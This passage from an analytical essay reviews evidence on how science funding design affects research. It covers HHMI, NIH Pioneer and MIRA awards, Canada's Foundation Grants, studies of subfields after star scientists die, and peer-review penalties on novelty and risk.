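The size of the increase in flops is less persuasive than it first appears, because the HHMI investigators published more papers of every kind. The two weighted comparisons put the increase in flops at 31% and 37%, and the increase in all papers at about 25%. This implies that flops per paper rose by only 4% to 9%, far too little to distinguish from chance. Without adjustment, investigators in both groups averaged about 3.5 flops each. There was also no reliable difference in the number of papers in the bottom quarter by citations. Still, the share of very successful papers rose while the share of weak ones doesn't seem to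 have fallen, which is slight evidence against the view that HHMI only selected talent.

The effect of money is harder to rule out. HHMI gave its investigators generous research budgets, and the study acknowledges that they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. It argues that papers per dollar is a poor measure if good ideas are scarce, because extra money then can't buy many more of them. It also cites the keywords, which describe the direction of the research rather than its quantity. Both points are fair, but a bigger budget can also change the direction of research, by paying for new equipment and for staff who know a technique that the laboratory has never used.

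Prestige is a less likely explanation. If other scientists cited HHMI investigators more because of the title, then papers published before the appointment should also have gained citations, since the appointment can't have improved those papers. Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang tested this separately and found only a modest effect. Their test doesn't cover every advantage of a famous title, such as a friendlier reception from journal editors, but prestige alone doesn't easily explain why the gap took four years to appear.

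Better students may have mattered more. The 73 HHMI investigators trained 83 people who later won one of the early-career prizes, or 1.1 each, while the 393 prizewinners in the comparison group trained 90, or about 0.2 each. Azoulay and colleagues think talented young researchers who wanted to explore probably sought out HHMI laboratories. Part of HHMI's gain might then have come from drawing these researchers away from other laboratories. If so, giving every laboratory the same terms would produce a smaller benefit than the study suggests, because the number of brilliant students would stay the same.

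The authors doubt that the result would carry over to ordinary applicants, and they warn that HHMI's programme may be hard to expand. Its detailed feedback takes elite reviewers a lot of time, so the quality of that feedback could fall if the programme grew. They also say that their findings are not a criticism of NIH. A public agency has to spread money across many institutions, and it can defend a grant to Congress more easily if it chose the project rather than the person.

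### The Pioneer Award: similar freedom inside NIH

NIH had already started its own experiment in 2004, partly because of complaints that its reviewers had become too conservative. The Director's Pioneer Award gave individual scientists $500,000 a year for five years, not counting overheads, and didn't require a project budget. By 2026, NJIT's *NIH Director's Pioneer Award (DP1 Clinical Trial Optional)* listed the award at $700,000 a year.

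Lal, Wilson and colleagues (2012), in *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award*, followed the first 35 winners to the end of 2011 and compared them with 35 holders of R01 project grants who had similar records and research areas. The two groups published similar numbers of papers, but 10% of the Pioneers' papers had at least 86 citations, compared with 3% of the R01 holders' papers. Ninety-four experts, who assessed up to five leading papers from each grant, rated the Pioneers' work as more influential and its methods as more innovative. However, a computer analysis of the papers' text didn't find that the Pioneers worked in more unusual areas.

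Pioneers had more money as well as more freedom, so this comparison has the same weakness as the HHMI study. To address this, the evaluators assembled 30 random sets of R01 grants, each costing about as much in total as the Pioneer programme. These sets contained two to three times as many grants and produced more papers, but the Pioneer programme did as well or better on citations and journal standing.

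That shows the Pioneer money was well spent, but not that freedom was the reason. The 35 matched R01 holders had ordinary project grants and also outperformed the random collections in citations per paper, so their advantage can't have come from the type of grant. Much of the Pioneers' advantage over typical R01 holders could likewise come from choosing outstanding people, although the evaluators note that differences between research areas might also contribute.

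The programme's 30 unsuccessful finalists are a better comparison group in one respect, because they sought the same award and reached the last round. Of their papers, 3% reached 86 citations, the same share as for the matched R01 holders. But the evaluators knew little about the finalists' later funding, and some finalists may have turned to safer work after losing, as applicants to the European Research Council seem to have done.

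Lal and colleagues also compared the Pioneers with 39 scientists HHMI appointed in 2005. The HHMI investigators published more, with a median of 37 papers compared with 21.5. The experts saw no difference in how innovative the two groups' methods were, and citations per dollar were similar, based on a rough estimate of funding. Both programmes gave scientists freedom, so HHMI's higher output probably reflects its larger budgets, its choice of people or the fields they worked in.

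### MIRA: more freedom for less money

A programme that gives scientists more freedom but a smaller budget would be a more useful test. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which funds much of NIH's basic biology, introduced something close to this in 2015, the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA). It supports a laboratory's whole research programme for five years without tying it to specific aims. In return, the scientist gives up other NIGMS grants. According to the blog Genes to Genomes, scientists with several R01s would probably receive less than before, but if a laboratory's work was disappointing, NIGMS would generally reduce its funding at renewal rather than end it.

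*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reports that some scientists were happy to accept less money in exchange for more stability, while others feared they would have to lay people off. The analysis also suggests that NIGMS was somewhat more willing than the scientists to trade grant size for length.

MIRA holders have been much more likely than R01 holders to keep their funding. FASEB, a federation of American biological societies, reports that 86% of the first MIRA grants to come up for renewal were renewed, compared with 45.3% of R01s. Among established scientists, the rates were 94% and 48%. These figures confirm that NIGMS kept its promise of stability, but not that the research was better, since the programme's rules made renewal easier.

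Robinson-Hamm (2022), in *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council*, reports the first results on output from NIGMS's comparison of MIRA holders with similar scientists on R01s. Established MIRA holders published more papers a year. So did early-career scientists in the first groups to receive the award, but more recent groups, who had had less time to publish, showed no difference. MIRA holders also applied for fewer grants from the rest of NIH, which presumably left them more time for research.

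These results suggest that HHMI's larger budgets weren't the only reason its investigators did well, but they are weak evidence about breakthroughs. Scientists had to choose MIRA, and those who did may have had many promising ideas and a dislike of paperwork. Papers and total citations also don't measure whether scientists took bigger risks. NIGMS has expanded the programme in any case, and by 2025, according to FASEB, it supported more than 70% of the scientists who received R01-equivalent funding from the institute.

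The National Cancer Institute, another part of NIH, has changed only the length of a grant, giving some early-career scientists two years of support on top of a five-year R01. *From improvised to intentional*, an article on the careers of physicians who do research, credits the extension with a nearly 40% rise in the number who won a second R01. Longer funding evidently helps people stay in research, but winning another project grant is weak evidence that they explored new ideas if panels prefer safe work.

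The choice of outcome can even reverse a comparison. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants funded by National Institutes of Health* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,594 grants for research in NIH's own laboratories and 97,054 for research elsewhere. Per dollar, the outside grants produced more papers and citations, but the in-house research had more influence on later clinical work.

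### Canada's Foundation Grants and the cost of judging people

Canada tried investigator funding nationally and then ended it. In 2014 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), the country's main public funder of health research, began a competition for Foundation Grants, which supported a scientist's whole research programme. It ran alongside a competition for ordinary Project Grants. CIHR's *2016 Foundation Grant and Project Grant results* lists 120 Foundation Grants of five to seven years, worth about 2.4 million Canadian dollars each. In the same round, 491 Project Grants and 127 one-year bridge grants totalled 376 million dollars.

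CIHR decided in April 2019 to end the Foundation Grants because some groups of applicants were less likely than others to win them. CIHR's *Key considerations for sunsetting the Foundation Grant program* reports that women made up 33.8% of Foundation applicants but only 25.8% of grant holders before CIHR intervened to equalise success rates. In the project competitions, they were 34.2% of applicants and 33.9% of grant holders. Scientists from outside Canada's 15 leading research universities were 9.7% of Foundation applicants and 2.1% of grant holders. Foundation winners were also older than applicants overall, and biomedical researchers did better than researchers in health services or public health.

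CIHR traced the gap between men and women to the first stage of the competition, where the quality of the applicant made up 75% of the score. At the second stage, where reviewers judged the proposed research, women's relative success held steady. Reviewers judging a person probably rely on reputation, which takes time to build and is easier to build at a famous university. A reform meant to free scientists from cautious project review can therefore strengthen the people who already dominate a field.

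The bias against women isn't inevitable, though. In the HHMI study, women were about 12 percentage points more likely than men with similar records to become investigators. Universities nominated HHMI's candidates, so we can't tell from its results how the same system would treat everyone who might want to apply. MIRA partly addresses the problem by holding a separate competition for early-career scientists.

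None of the Canadian figures show whether Foundation Grants led to better science. In its *Operating Support Program Evaluation*, CIHR (2023) found that it collected too little information on results to judge whether its grant programmes were meeting their aims. Its main source was a report that grant holders were meant to fill in 18 months after their funding ended, and many never returned it. CIHR had completed the evaluation by early 2020, when many of the longer Foundation Grants still had years to run.

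## 2010 to 2019: what happened to fields when a leading scientist died

If funding people strengthens scientists who already dominate a field, as it may have done in Canada, the harm depends on how those scientists affect the research around them. Economists can study this by looking at what happens after a leading scientist dies, because the timing of a death usually has nothing to do with the state of the research. They can treat the death as a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one, as a deliberate experiment would. We would learn little from comparing fields that have a leading scientist with fields that don't, because leading scientists may choose promising fields and leave once the good problems run out.

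### Co-authors who lost a star

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang began by studying the co-authors of stars who died, in *Superstar Extinction* (2010). From a list of 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession, they picked out 112 who had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. These stars had 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools. The economists matched almost all of these co-authors to co-authors of living stars, choosing people with similar careers and publication records. They then compared how the two groups' output changed, giving more weight to papers in more highly cited journals.

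After a star's death, the co-authors' output fell by about 8%. Part of the drop was papers they would have written with the star, but their output without the star also fell, by about 5%. The drop became clear only after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing, which makes grief an unlikely explanation. When the economists assigned random death dates to living stars, they found no effect.

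Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas. Output fell by about 17% among the quarter of co-authors whose keywords overlapped most with the star's, compared with 6.5% for the rest, though this difference is barely statistically significant. If losing a patron had mattered most, co-authors of well-connected stars should have suffered more, but the researchers found no sign of this for stars with ties to NIH review panels. Former trainees and people who worked at the same institution as the star did no worse than other co-authors. The researchers couldn't rule out some kinds of patronage, such as influence over journal editors.

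This result suggests that stars are valuable, at least to their co-authors. In Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), Graff Zivin recalls that the researchers had expected co-authors to compete for the star's position, but found all of them publishing less. The next question was whether other scientists had filled the gap.

### Drawing the borders of 3,076 subfields

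To answer it, Azoulay and colleagues needed to follow people who had never worked with the star. For the 2019 study they drew up a larger list of 12,935 stars. Scientists qualified if they had heavy NIH funding, many citations or patents, membership in a national academy, or a prestigious award. HHMI investigators and the early-career prizewinners from the HHMI study all counted, so "star" covers more people here than the word suggests. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61 and with an average of 138 published papers. At least 229 died after a long illness and 185 died suddenly.

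The harder problem was deciding which papers belonged to a star's field. The researchers used an algorithm from PubMed, the National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers. The algorithm measures how closely two papers are related by comparing the words in their titles and abstracts and the keywords that professional indexers assign. If the researchers had used citations or co-authorship instead, the star's death might have changed which papers counted as part of the field.

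Each subfield consisted of one paper that the star had published as last author in their last five years, plus the papers the algorithm identified as related to it. Life scientists reserve the last author position for the head of the laboratory. For example, the yeast geneticist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in that period. For one, a 1998 paper on how budding yeast forms spores, the algorithm identified 72 related papers.

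These subfields are very small. By the year of the star's death, the average one contained about 76 papers, and half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star shared no papers. They are closer to research topics than to fields in the everyday sense, so outsiders could transform the study of yeast spores, for example, without changing much in genetics.

The researchers matched the 3,076 subfields that lost a star with 31,142 that didn't. To find controls, they looked in the same journal and year for papers that had similar numbers of authors and citations and whose last author was a living star at a similar career stage. Herskowitz's paper had ten such matches, including one on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The two groups of subfields were almost the same size in the year of the death, and their output had followed similar paths until then. They used difference-in-differences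 to compare the two groups after the death, adjusting for calendar year and subfield age.

### Fewer papers from collaborators, more from everyone else

After a star died, the number of papers by the star's past coauthors fell by 20.7% relative to the controls, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Total output rose by 5.2%, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about −1% to 11%, so the true effect could be zero.

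The total can rise despite the collaborators' steep decline because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers:

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ 5.4%

Grants followed the same pattern. The number of NIH grants supporting collaborators' papers fell by about 23%, while the number supporting other people's papers rose by about 12%.

The 8.6% increase is relative to the control subfields. In the raw data, activity in both groups of subfields peaked about two years before the death and then declined, partly because the algorithm tends to pick papers published close in time to the starting paper. The subfields that lost a star declined more slowly. Undark wrongly reports the figures as growth of 8.6% a year for newcomers and a fall of about 20% a year for collaborators. They are average differences from the controls over the whole period after the death, and they don't compound.

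The researchers also left the star's own papers out of the totals so that losing them wouldn't count as a decline in the subfield. Stars had been authors on about 15% of the papers in their subfields, on average. If they would have kept up that share, a 5.2% rise in everyone else's output would not have made up for the lost papers. The study is much better evidence that a star's death changes who works on a topic than that it increases the total amount of work.

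The most striking result concerns citations. The researchers sorted the papers by non-collaborators into six classes by citation percentile. Their statistical model gives a coefficient b for each class, which converts to a percentage change as

100 × (e^b − 1)

The coefficients for the three most cited classes are 0.125, 0.232 and 0.320, which correspond to rises of about 13%, 26% and 38%. In an online appendix, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin report separate estimates for foreseeable and unforeseeable deaths.

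| Papers by non-collaborators, by citation rank | All deaths | Anticipated deaths | Sudden deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | +8.6% | +13.7% | +2.6% |
| Bottom quarter | −2.8% | +4.4% | −9.7% |
| Second quarter | +0.8% | +8.5% | −6.7% |
| Third quarter | +3.1% | +9.7% | −3.9% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13.3% | +16.3% | +9.4% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26.1% | +23.9% | +27.5% |
| Top 1% | +37.7% | +39.5% | +36.3% |

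Sudden deaths are a better natural experiment than anticipated ones, because a star with a long illness can choose successors and wind down projects, and outsiders may expect the death. But the overall rise of 8.6% comes mainly from the anticipated deaths, and the 2.6% rise after sudden deaths is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance, but the 8.6% figure is still less certain than it looks.

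The evidence for a rise in highly cited papers is much stronger, because the rise is about the same size in both groups. After a sudden death, outsiders seem to have published about as many papers as before, but more highly cited ones.

However, the absolute numbers are small. By the time of the star's death, non-collaborators had published an average of only about 1.3 top 1% papers per subfield. The 95% interval for the increase in such papers is also wide, from about 17% to 61%. Some of the increase may have come from citations shifting to newcomers whose work was no better than before. A living star would have kept publishing papers for others to cite, and without those papers, later authors may have cited the newcomers instead.

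### The newcomers and their ideas

The extra papers came mostly from outsiders, who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's rivals. These outsiders were not necessarily young or new to science, and few were famous when they entered the subfield. But a disproportionate share of the extra papers came from people who later became stars, at least among the scientists whose rise to stardom the researchers could date.

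The outsiders worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on different sources. The number of papers that closely resembled the star's own paper increased by about 10%, while the increase in more distant papers was small and uncertain. Papers that cited nothing from within the subfield increased by about 14%, while those that cited some of its existing work didn't increase. The increase was also larger for papers that didn't cite the star (16%) than for those that did (8%), and it was concentrated among papers that cited recent work.

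Azoulay told Undark that the researchers don't know whether the newcomers were turning against the star. The newcomers' citations don't show that they rejected the star's ideas, because someone who brings a new technique from another subfield will naturally cite the literature on that technique, whether or not they think the star was mistaken.

The newcomers' papers weren't especially disruptive either. Azoulay and colleagues measured this with a version of the disruption index that omits R, the term that can distort the standard score. The increase was around 13% to 17% for papers in the middle and upper-middle of the range, and close to zero for the most disruptive 5%. Despite the index's faults, this result fits the evidence on topics. Researchers in the subfields kept asking much the same questions and gained some new ways of answering them, a smaller change than the overthrow of a false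 doctrine that Planck had in mind.

### Did the stars keep outsiders away?

Azoulay and colleagues found that few stars were in a position to keep newcomers out by rejecting their grant applications or papers. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH study section in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. Leaving these six out hardly changed the results. The count of panel members may be too low, since figures in the 2010 study imply that five of its 112 stars had served on an NIH panel in their last five years. Even that is less than 5%, far too few to explain the pattern.

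These counts don't cover every form of control. A star can review papers for a journal without being its editor, or tell a colleague on a panel what to think of an application. Still, if formal power isn't the main explanation, outsiders may have chosen to stay away.

Suppose a scientist has a new method that she could use in a star's subfield or in another one. She thinks it has a 30% chance of being adopted in the star's subfield, because everyone there compares new work with the star's approach. In the other subfield the chance is 40%, so she goes there. If the star dies and the chance in the first subfield rises to 50%, she'll switch. Nobody rejected her work, so a search of panel decisions wouldn't reveal the star's influence.

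The physicist Aaron Clauset says in Undark that star scientists can have power without exerting it, because many other people have a stake in the success of their ideas. The philosopher Kevin Zollman adds that scientists have more ideas than time, and may drop one that would take a lot of effort to get accepted.

To test this explanation, the researchers split the subfields into halves by various characteristics and estimated the rise in non-collaborators' papers for each half. The first four rows below cover all the stars. The rest cover only the subfields of the more highly cited stars, where most of the entry took place.

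| Characteristic | Rise in the lower half | Rise in the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Star's number of papers | 6.1% | 12.3% |
| Star's citations | 3.7% | 13.3% |
| Star's NIH funding | 1.4% | 17.6% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| How closely related the subfield's papers are | 22.4% | 6.9% |
| How often its papers cite one another | 17.5% | 10.1% |
| How far its scientists form cliques of co-authors | 13.8% | 6.6% |
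| Editorials written by the star's collaborators | 15.8% | 9.0% |
| Collaborators on NIH panels | 14.3% | −7.5% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19.0% | 8.8% |

The rise was larger when the star was more eminent, as we would expect if stars deterred outsiders. Outsiders entered less where the remaining scientists formed a tight group, or where the star's collaborators wrote many editorials (a sign that they held editorial posts), sat on NIH panels or received much of the funding. Formal power may therefore still matter when the star's collaborators hold it.

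These comparisons between subfields are weaker evidence than the main results. The timing of a death is close to random, so the changes in who published, what they cited and how often others cited them can reasonably be attributed to the death. But star eminence and close-knit subfields were not randomly assigned. Subfields with eminent stars may differ in many other ways, and the authors describe these comparisons as correlations. Many of the gaps could also be due to chance. None of the three gaps for close-knit subfields is statistically significant, and the −7.5% comes from a small group of subfields and has a wide margin of error.

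Another possible explanation is money. The sharpest contrast among the stars is in their NIH funding. When a heavily funded scientist dies, a lot of grant money eventually becomes available to other people, who may use it to enter the subfield. That would produce the same pattern even if nobody had felt deterred.

Outsiders may also have stayed away because the star's laboratory was likely to solve the problems first, so working on them elsewhere would have wasted effort. If so, the death left work for others to take up, but the star had not been holding the field back. The newcomers cited different sources, which is some evidence against this explanation, because people who simply continued the star's programme would probably have cited more of the subfield's existing work. But the unfinished work could also have attracted people with different training.

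The researchers didn't interview any of the newcomers, so we don't know how many had heard about the death. Undark also suggests that journal editors may have accepted more papers from other people because they were receiving fewer from the star's circle.

### Stars who stay too long

Azoulay and colleagues ended the abstract of their 2018 working paper by saying that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published abstract leaves out this claim, and the evidence for it is mixed.

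In its favour, the rise in outsiders' papers was about twice as large in subfields where activity had already slowed before the death (14%, compared with 7% in busier ones). The researchers also found that, among stars who didn't die early, output of highly cited papers peaked sooner than total output, then dropped more steeply.

However, stars who died at 60 or younger account for most of the effect, and the estimate for older stars is close to zero. If the problem were ageing scientists defending old ideas, the deaths of the oldest stars should have made the most difference. Azoulay and colleagues also found that more outsiders tended to enter where the star's recent work had been ahead of the subfield, judging by how new its references and keywords were. These stars seem to have been formidable competitors at the height of their careers, who would deter outsiders more while alive and leave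 more room for others when they died.

So the study supports Planck's idea that a death can open up a topic, but not his explanation that it removes an old generation unable to accept new truths. A rule that forced scientists to retire at 70 would mostly remove the kind of scientist whose death seems to have made little difference to outsiders.

### What the newcomers would have done instead

Azoulay and colleagues found that the non-collaborators did not publish more papers or win more NIH grants overall. Their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere.

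It is hard to say whether science as a whole benefited, because nobody can observe the papers the newcomers would otherwise have written. If an immunologist writes an influential paper on a dead star's topic but abandons an equally influential paper on another topic, science gains nothing overall. Undark reports that the newcomers' papers in the star's subfield tended to attract more citations than their earlier work, which suggests the move was worthwhile. But papers on a well-known topic have a larger audience, so they may attract more citations without being better.

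The study also starts at the end of the star's career. A scientist who discouraged newcomers late in their career may have created the subfield decades earlier, and the authors think that stars' overall contribution is probably positive. They suggest that control over a new field might even help by keeping people working with shared methods and assumptions long enough for results to accumulate. The prospect of leading a field may also persuade scientists to take the risks needed to start one. The authors can't weigh these benefits against the harms with their data, so they don't draw policy conclusions.

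They are also cautious about applying the findings to other sciences. Most biomedical scientists work in medium-sized laboratories grouped around narrow topics. In particle physics, where everyone shares a few enormous machines, the rules for access to equipment may favour insiders after a leader dies. In mathematics, where people often work alone, newcomers may face fewer obstacles to begin with. Subfields with many clinical trials were the closest the researchers could get to expensive, centralised science. The estimates there were similar in size but too imprecise to support a conclusion.

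### Losses that others did not make good

Research on the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany is less encouraging about what happens when a field loses its leading scientists. From 1933 the government drove out mostly Jewish scientists, including many of the best in their fields. Its reasons were unrelated to the progress of their research, so economists can use the dismissals much as they use deaths.

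In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2012) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that those who stayed became less productive when their department lost colleagues, even very distinguished ones. This agrees with the 2010 study of star deaths, in which working at the same institution made no difference. In an earlier version of the paper, he also reports that the quality of professors' co-authors strongly affected their output, which fits the 2010 study too. Doctoral students did depend on the quality of the local faculty, probably because they had no contacts elsewhere yet.

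Waldinger later compared how the dismissals and the Allied bombing of science buildings affected departments. According to Clarivate, a research analytics company, he found that losing 10% of a department's scientists cut its output four times as much as losing 10% of its facilities. The damage from the dismissals also lasted longer, and he says they "effectively killed departments".

Losing top scientists badly damaged German departments but brought fresh ideas to American subfields, partly because the two kinds of study measure different things. Anyone with a relevant idea can contribute to a subfield, wherever they work, but a department has to hire replacements, and Germany had driven out many of the people it could have hired. The dismissals also removed many scientists at once, whereas a death removes only one. Many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad, so science as a whole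 lost less than German universities did.

The comparison limits what we can infer from the deaths of leading scientists. Outsiders can enter a subfield only if other institutions have trained and paid them. The 2019 study describes what happens when a large, well-funded system loses one leading scientist. It gives no reason to think that a field would benefit from losing many of its best people.

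Newer research has mostly refined the finding about co-authors. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, studied 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and 9,263 pairings of a star with a co-author. They measured the distance between two scientists' expertise by comparing the journals they published in. Two journals count as close if they cite the same journals in similar proportions, and the distance between two scientists is the average journal distance over all pairings of their papers.

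The quality of research fell significantly only for co-authors whose expertise was close to the star's. The number of papers fell for both close and very distant co-authors, while those in between were relatively unaffected. Si and Wang suggest that close co-authors lost a source of ideas, and distant ones lost a specialist whose skills they couldn't easily replace. The result for close co-authors fits the 2010 study well, but the fall in papers for distant co-authors is less certain. When Si and Wang estimated the effect separately for each group, one statistical method showed an increase for distant co-authors. They attribute this to the method, because the increase disappeared when they used a model designed for counts.

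The claim about outsiders has had less scrutiny. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) reuses the 2019 study's subfields but adjusts for the star deaths rather than retesting their effect. Si and Wang followed only co-authors. The evidence that outsiders move in after a death and produce heavily cited work therefore still comes mainly from one group of American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003.

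## 2012 to 2026: do grant reviewers penalise novelty and risk?

The 1981 experiment on NSF proposals couldn't detect a dislike of bold work if all reviewers shared it. Since 2012, several groups have looked for such a dislike by measuring how novel or risky projects are and checking whether reviewers treat the bolder ones worse. Most found a penalty, but they disagree about whether it falls on novelty or on risk, and when in the process it appears.

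### A randomised competition at a medical school

The closest thing to a controlled experiment took place at Harvard Medical School. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a competition there for new ideas about endocrine (hormonal) disease. It attracted 150 proposals of about six pages each. The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from the university. About a third had published on the disease, another third had written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no connection to it. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

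A librarian gave each proposal keywords from the National Library of Medicine's list, about 12 on average. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a biomedical paper. A proposal with 12 keywords has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so if 13 of them are new, its novelty is about 20%.

Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight line fitted to the data gives a drop of 2.67 points from the least to the most novel proposal, but it summarises this pattern poorly. An earlier version of the paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), gave a more modest average effect, in which one standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal by about 7 places in the ranking of 150. Doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the penalty.

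Boudreau and colleagues randomised who read each proposal but couldn't randomise its novelty, so they adjusted for its topic and length, the author's publication record and other factors. They had this information only for some of the proposals from inside the university, which left 689 scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, so the most novel fifth may have contained only ten or so. If a few of those were weak, about 14 evaluators would have marked each one down, and the result would look like a penalty for novelty. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

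Their other main result is more secure. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals that were close to their own expertise, and the closest evaluators scored about 0.9 points below the most distant ones. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so closeness itself probably caused the gap.

Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists were harsher because they noticed more faults. If specialists had been protecting their own research from competition, they should also have been hard on conventional proposals, which compete most directly with existing research. But conventional proposals did better than the most novel ones.

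Reviewers on NIH panels know who is applying, so they can also favour particular applicants. According to Boudreau and colleagues, an early draft of Danielle Li's study of these panels reported that members were kinder to applicants whose work they had cited, but also better at judging the quality of those applicants' research. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes that the benefits of this knowledge are at least as large as the harm from the bias. Replacing experts with impartial strangers could therefore make funding decisions worse. The NIH specialists may have been generous where the Harvard ones were harsh because citing someone suggests that you already value their work, whereas sharing a topic with them doesn't.

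### Ideas that are new, but not too new

In *NIH Funding and the Pursuit of Edge Science* (2020), Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen looked at the age of the ideas that NIH pays for. They found, as Franzoni and Veugelers report, that NIH was more likely to support work on ideas 7 to 10 years old than work on newer or older ones. Its support for the newest ideas had also declined over several decades.

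This finding fits the Harvard result, in which some novelty helped and a lot of it hurt. But it is based on papers that acknowledged NIH funding, so it covers only research that NIH agreed to fund. The papers would look much the same if few scientists had applied to work on very new ideas.

In European and Swiss programmes designed for bold research, applicants with a record of novel work were less likely than other applicants to win funding.

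### Risk and the renewal of 103,164 grants

The studies above measured novelty rather than risk. The main study of risk, Azoulay and Greenblatt's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), examined 103,164 periods of R01 funding between 1980 and 2015 and checked whether NIH renewed each grant at the end. NIH renewed the grant in 45.2% of cases.

In a revised abstract, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk taking as committing in advance to a project whose possible outcomes are more spread out, or less well understood, than those of the available alternatives. They could not observe that choice directly across 100,000 grants, so they inferred it from the papers each grant produced, using four measures. The table gives the difference in renewal rates, in percentage points, after adjusting for characteristics of the scientist, the institution and the grant.

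| Measure | What counts as high risk | Safest tenth compared with the middle | Riskiest tenth compared with the middle | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | The best and worst papers are far apart in citations | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | The most disruptive paper scores high on the disruption index | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Many keyword pairs are new to the scientist's work of the past five years | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
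| Standing out | Many keyword pairs are absent from the proposals of others funded through the same panel | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

The tenths in the disruption row are based on a paper's rank among all biomedical papers from the same year, while those in the other rows are based on how the grants rank against one another.

These gaps are large. On the first measure, the riskiest grants were about a fifth less likely to be renewed than the safest. The pattern held across NIH's institutes and stayed fairly stable over time.

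On every measure, though, the safest tenth gained more than the riskiest tenth lost. For disruption, the advantage of the safest tenth makes up 80% of the gap, and the most disruptive grants even did better than those just below them. So panels may reward caution more than they punish boldness. The gap between a safe project and a bold one is the same either way, but moderately ambitious projects lose out to very safe ones too. The largest of the four gaps also depends on the disruption index, the least trustworthy of the measures.

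Some scientists may have let their grants lapse without applying for renewal, but Azoulay and Greenblatt doubt that this was common. In 2015, NIH renewed 35.9% of the grants in their sample and, under a slightly broader definition, approved 34.5% of the renewal applications it received. If many grant holders hadn't applied, the first figure would be well below the second. And if risk-takers didn't apply because they expected to be rejected, that is arguably part of the penalty.

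A bigger problem is that the measures may not capture risk. A grant that produced one hit and one flop might have funded a risky project, or it might have funded an ordinary one with a badly executed experiment. In the second case, the panel would have been right to mark it down. The study also leaves out grants that produced no papers, which probably include some of the boldest failures. Azoulay and Greenblatt describe their results as robust correlations and don't claim that risk caused the lower renewal rates.

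One of their checks covered scientists who had proposed a change of direction in their original application, which the panel had approved. When these scientists changed direction as planned, they faced about the same penalty as those whose proposals had stayed close to their earlier work. That is hard to explain as a reaction to poor work.

Azoulay and Greenblatt think the full penalty is larger than their estimates, because panels had presumably already rejected many risky projects before the first grant. This is plausible, but panels judge a first application on promises and a renewal partly on results, so the penalty could be larger or smaller for first applications than for renewals. In a proposal for reforming NIH, Azoulay (2023) suggests using the agency's records of unsuccessful applications to measure it. Outsiders can't normally get these records. Even NIH staff see only average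 scores, because the agency destroys individual reviewers' scores to protect confidentiality.

### Why novelty can help when risk hurts

Azoulay and Greenblatt also measured novelty as the share of a grant's keyword pairs that had first appeared in any biomedical paper within the previous three years. More novel grants were more likely to win renewal, and this bonus was about as large as the penalty for risk. Controlling for novelty barely changed the risk penalty.

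Both results can hold because a new idea may be easy to test. Azoulay and Greenblatt give the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed in the 1980s that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most doctors blamed stress and acid, so the idea was very novel, but testing it was fairly simple. Marshall and Warren looked for the bacteria in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis. Judah Folkman's early work on how tumours grow blood vessels was much riskier. Other scientists thought his findings were uncertain and hard to build on, and few followed them up for more than a decade. By then the topic was no longer new.

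A panel can therefore like new ideas but dislike uncertainty. That kind of panel will favour what Azoulay and Greenblatt call "safe" novelty, such as a recent technique that is almost sure to work on the applicant's problem.

This also helps explain why studies of novelty disagree. Suppose novelty adds five percentage points to a project's chance of funding and risk subtracts five. If nearly all the novel proposals in a competition are also risky, a study that measures only novelty will find no effect. If most of them are safe, it will find that novelty improves the chance of funding.

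The timing of the review probably matters too. The Harvard evaluators had six pages describing an idea that nobody had tried. A panel deciding on a renewal can read the papers from the first grant, so a novel idea that worked is no longer much of a risk.

### What changes when reviewers meet

The Harvard evaluators never met, but most large funders hold panel meetings. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, reviewers first score proposals independently, and a panel then discusses them and recommends winners. Thomas Feliciani and colleagues (2026) examined these two stages separately, using ten years of applications to the foundation.

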